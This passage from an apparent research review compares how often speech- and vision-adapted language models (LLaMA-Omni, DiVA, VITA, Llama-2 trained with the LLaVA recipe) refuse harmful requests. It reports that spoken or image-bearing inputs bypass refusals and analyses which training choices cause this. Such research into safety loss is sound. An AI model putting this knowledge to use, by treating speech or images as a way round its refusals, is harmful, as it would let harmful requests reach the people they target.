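The pair doesn't show which part of the adaptation was responsible. LLaMA-Omni differs from the pipeline both in its input, since speech reaches its backbone as vectors from a connector instead of as text, and in its weights, since its developers retrained the whole backbone on spoken instructions. The changed weights aren't enough to cause the failure, because the model still refused 98.46 percent of the written requests with the same weights. Perhaps the backbone can still refuse, but the connector's vectors don't trigger it to do so. Or the retraining may have taught the backbone to give any spoken request a quick, helpful answer. A version trained with the same data and connector but a frozen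 backbone would help distinguish these explanations.

Poor comprehension of speech could also contribute to weak refusals. LLaMA-Omni scored 27.47 percent on the spoken science questions, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. But those recordings last 19 seconds on average and contain a question with four options, while the average AdvBench request lasts about 5 seconds. On shorter open-ended questions, LLaMA-Omni did much better, scoring 3.70 out of 5 when they were spoken and 4.39 when they were written.

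DiVA's results make poor comprehension an even less likely explanation. DiVA did as badly as LLaMA-Omni on the spoken science questions and scored almost the same on the open-ended ones (3.67 out of 5), yet it refused 98.27 percent of the spoken harmful requests. The two models therefore behaved in opposite ways despite having similar backbones and similar trouble understanding speech. The most obvious difference is that DiVA's developers trained it to respond to speech as its frozen backbone would respond to a transcript, including when the backbone would refuse.

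As with SALMONN, an answer can lack a refusal phrase without being harmful, so the 87 points may overstate the rise in harm. But much of the rise was real, since JALMBench's judge rated 66 percent of LLaMA-Omni's answers to plain spoken requests as harmful.

Other models in VoiceBench also refused much less often in speech than in text. VITA's refusal rate fell from 95.19 to 26.73 percent, and that of Mini-Omni, which uses a Qwen2 backbone with half a billion parameters, fell from 86.35 to 37.12 percent. Qwen2-Audio's rate was 96.73 percent in both. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that leading models refuse harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but do worse when the danger comes from the speaker or the surroundings rather than the words. The loss of refusals in speech thus results from particular training methods and is avoidable.

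### The nearest controlled experiment used images

Lee and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat every 400 steps as they adapted it to images. They followed the public recipe for the vision model LLaVA v1.5, which trains only the connector first, then the connector and the backbone together. To rule out harmful training data as a cause of lost refusals, they removed any example whose text Llama Guard 3 marked as unsafe or whose image a detector flagged as explicit.

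The harmful-answer rate on written requests rose as training went on, but the 44-point rise reported earlier averages two very different benchmarks. The rate rose from 6.5 to 26.2 percent on SORRY-Bench and from 10.9 to 58.1 percent on WildJailbreak, which contains prompts that try to trick a model. The reported averages imply that WildJailbreak makes up nearly nine tenths of the weighting. The SORRY-Bench rise of about 20 points is therefore a better measure of how training changed the model's responses to plain requests.

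The model lost little else. Its average score on seven text benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and other languages, was 51.4 percent both before and after. Lee and colleagues also repeated the training with some of the 32 layers frozen. Freezing layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusals, brought the harmful-answer rate on written requests down to 41.3 percent. Freezing layers 15 to 31 protected nothing, with a rate of 61.6 percent, although it kept almost twice as many layers unchanged. The protection thus depends on which layers stay fixed. (Its size is uncertain, because the rate without any freezing is 54.4 percent in the main results and 58.6 percent in this comparison.)

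The control for harmful data is less certain in the Vicuna version of the experiment. The four scores for this version are identical to those Lee and colleagues report for the public LLaVA v1.5 7B, which has the same backbone and recipe. So they may have tested the public model itself, whose developers did not use the filtered dataset. The main result with Llama does not depend on the Vicuna version.

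Adding safety examples during image training cut the harmful-answer rate from 96.2 to 3.1 percent on requests with images, but only from 54.4 to 44.8 percent on written requests. If speech works the same way, adding spoken refusals to the training data may not do much to make a model refuse harmful written requests.

The vision figures probably don't apply directly to speech, because the two kinds of training use different instructions. Image training data pairs pictures with typed instructions, so it trains the model to respond helpfully to typed text. Speech models often learn from spoken instructions, which may leave their handling of typed ones largely unchanged. The results are consistent with this difference. The vision model lost many of its refusals to written requests, while LLaMA-Omni kept them and failed on spoken ones. A developer who tested only written requests would therefore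 notice the vision model's lost refusals but miss LLaMA-Omni's failures.

The recipe also retrains the whole backbone, as LLaMA-Omni's does, so the figures don't apply to models with frozen backbones, such as DiVA. For models trained with LoRA, such as SALMONN, the loss of typed refusals could fall anywhere between the losses for frozen and fully retrained backbones.

Requests with images also differ from spoken ones in content. A recorded question contains the same words as the written version, but a harmful request with an image often puts part of its meaning in the picture, where a model may miss it. *MMAligner* (2026) examines this problem in four open vision models, whose refusal rates fell by an average of 31.61 points when harmful requests included images. It sorted the replies that weren't refusals by whether they addressed the harmful request, and concluded that the models had understood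 the requests but failed to refuse them. These tests compare two kinds of input to finished models, so they measure the visual equivalent of a speech-input gap, not how training changed the original text models.
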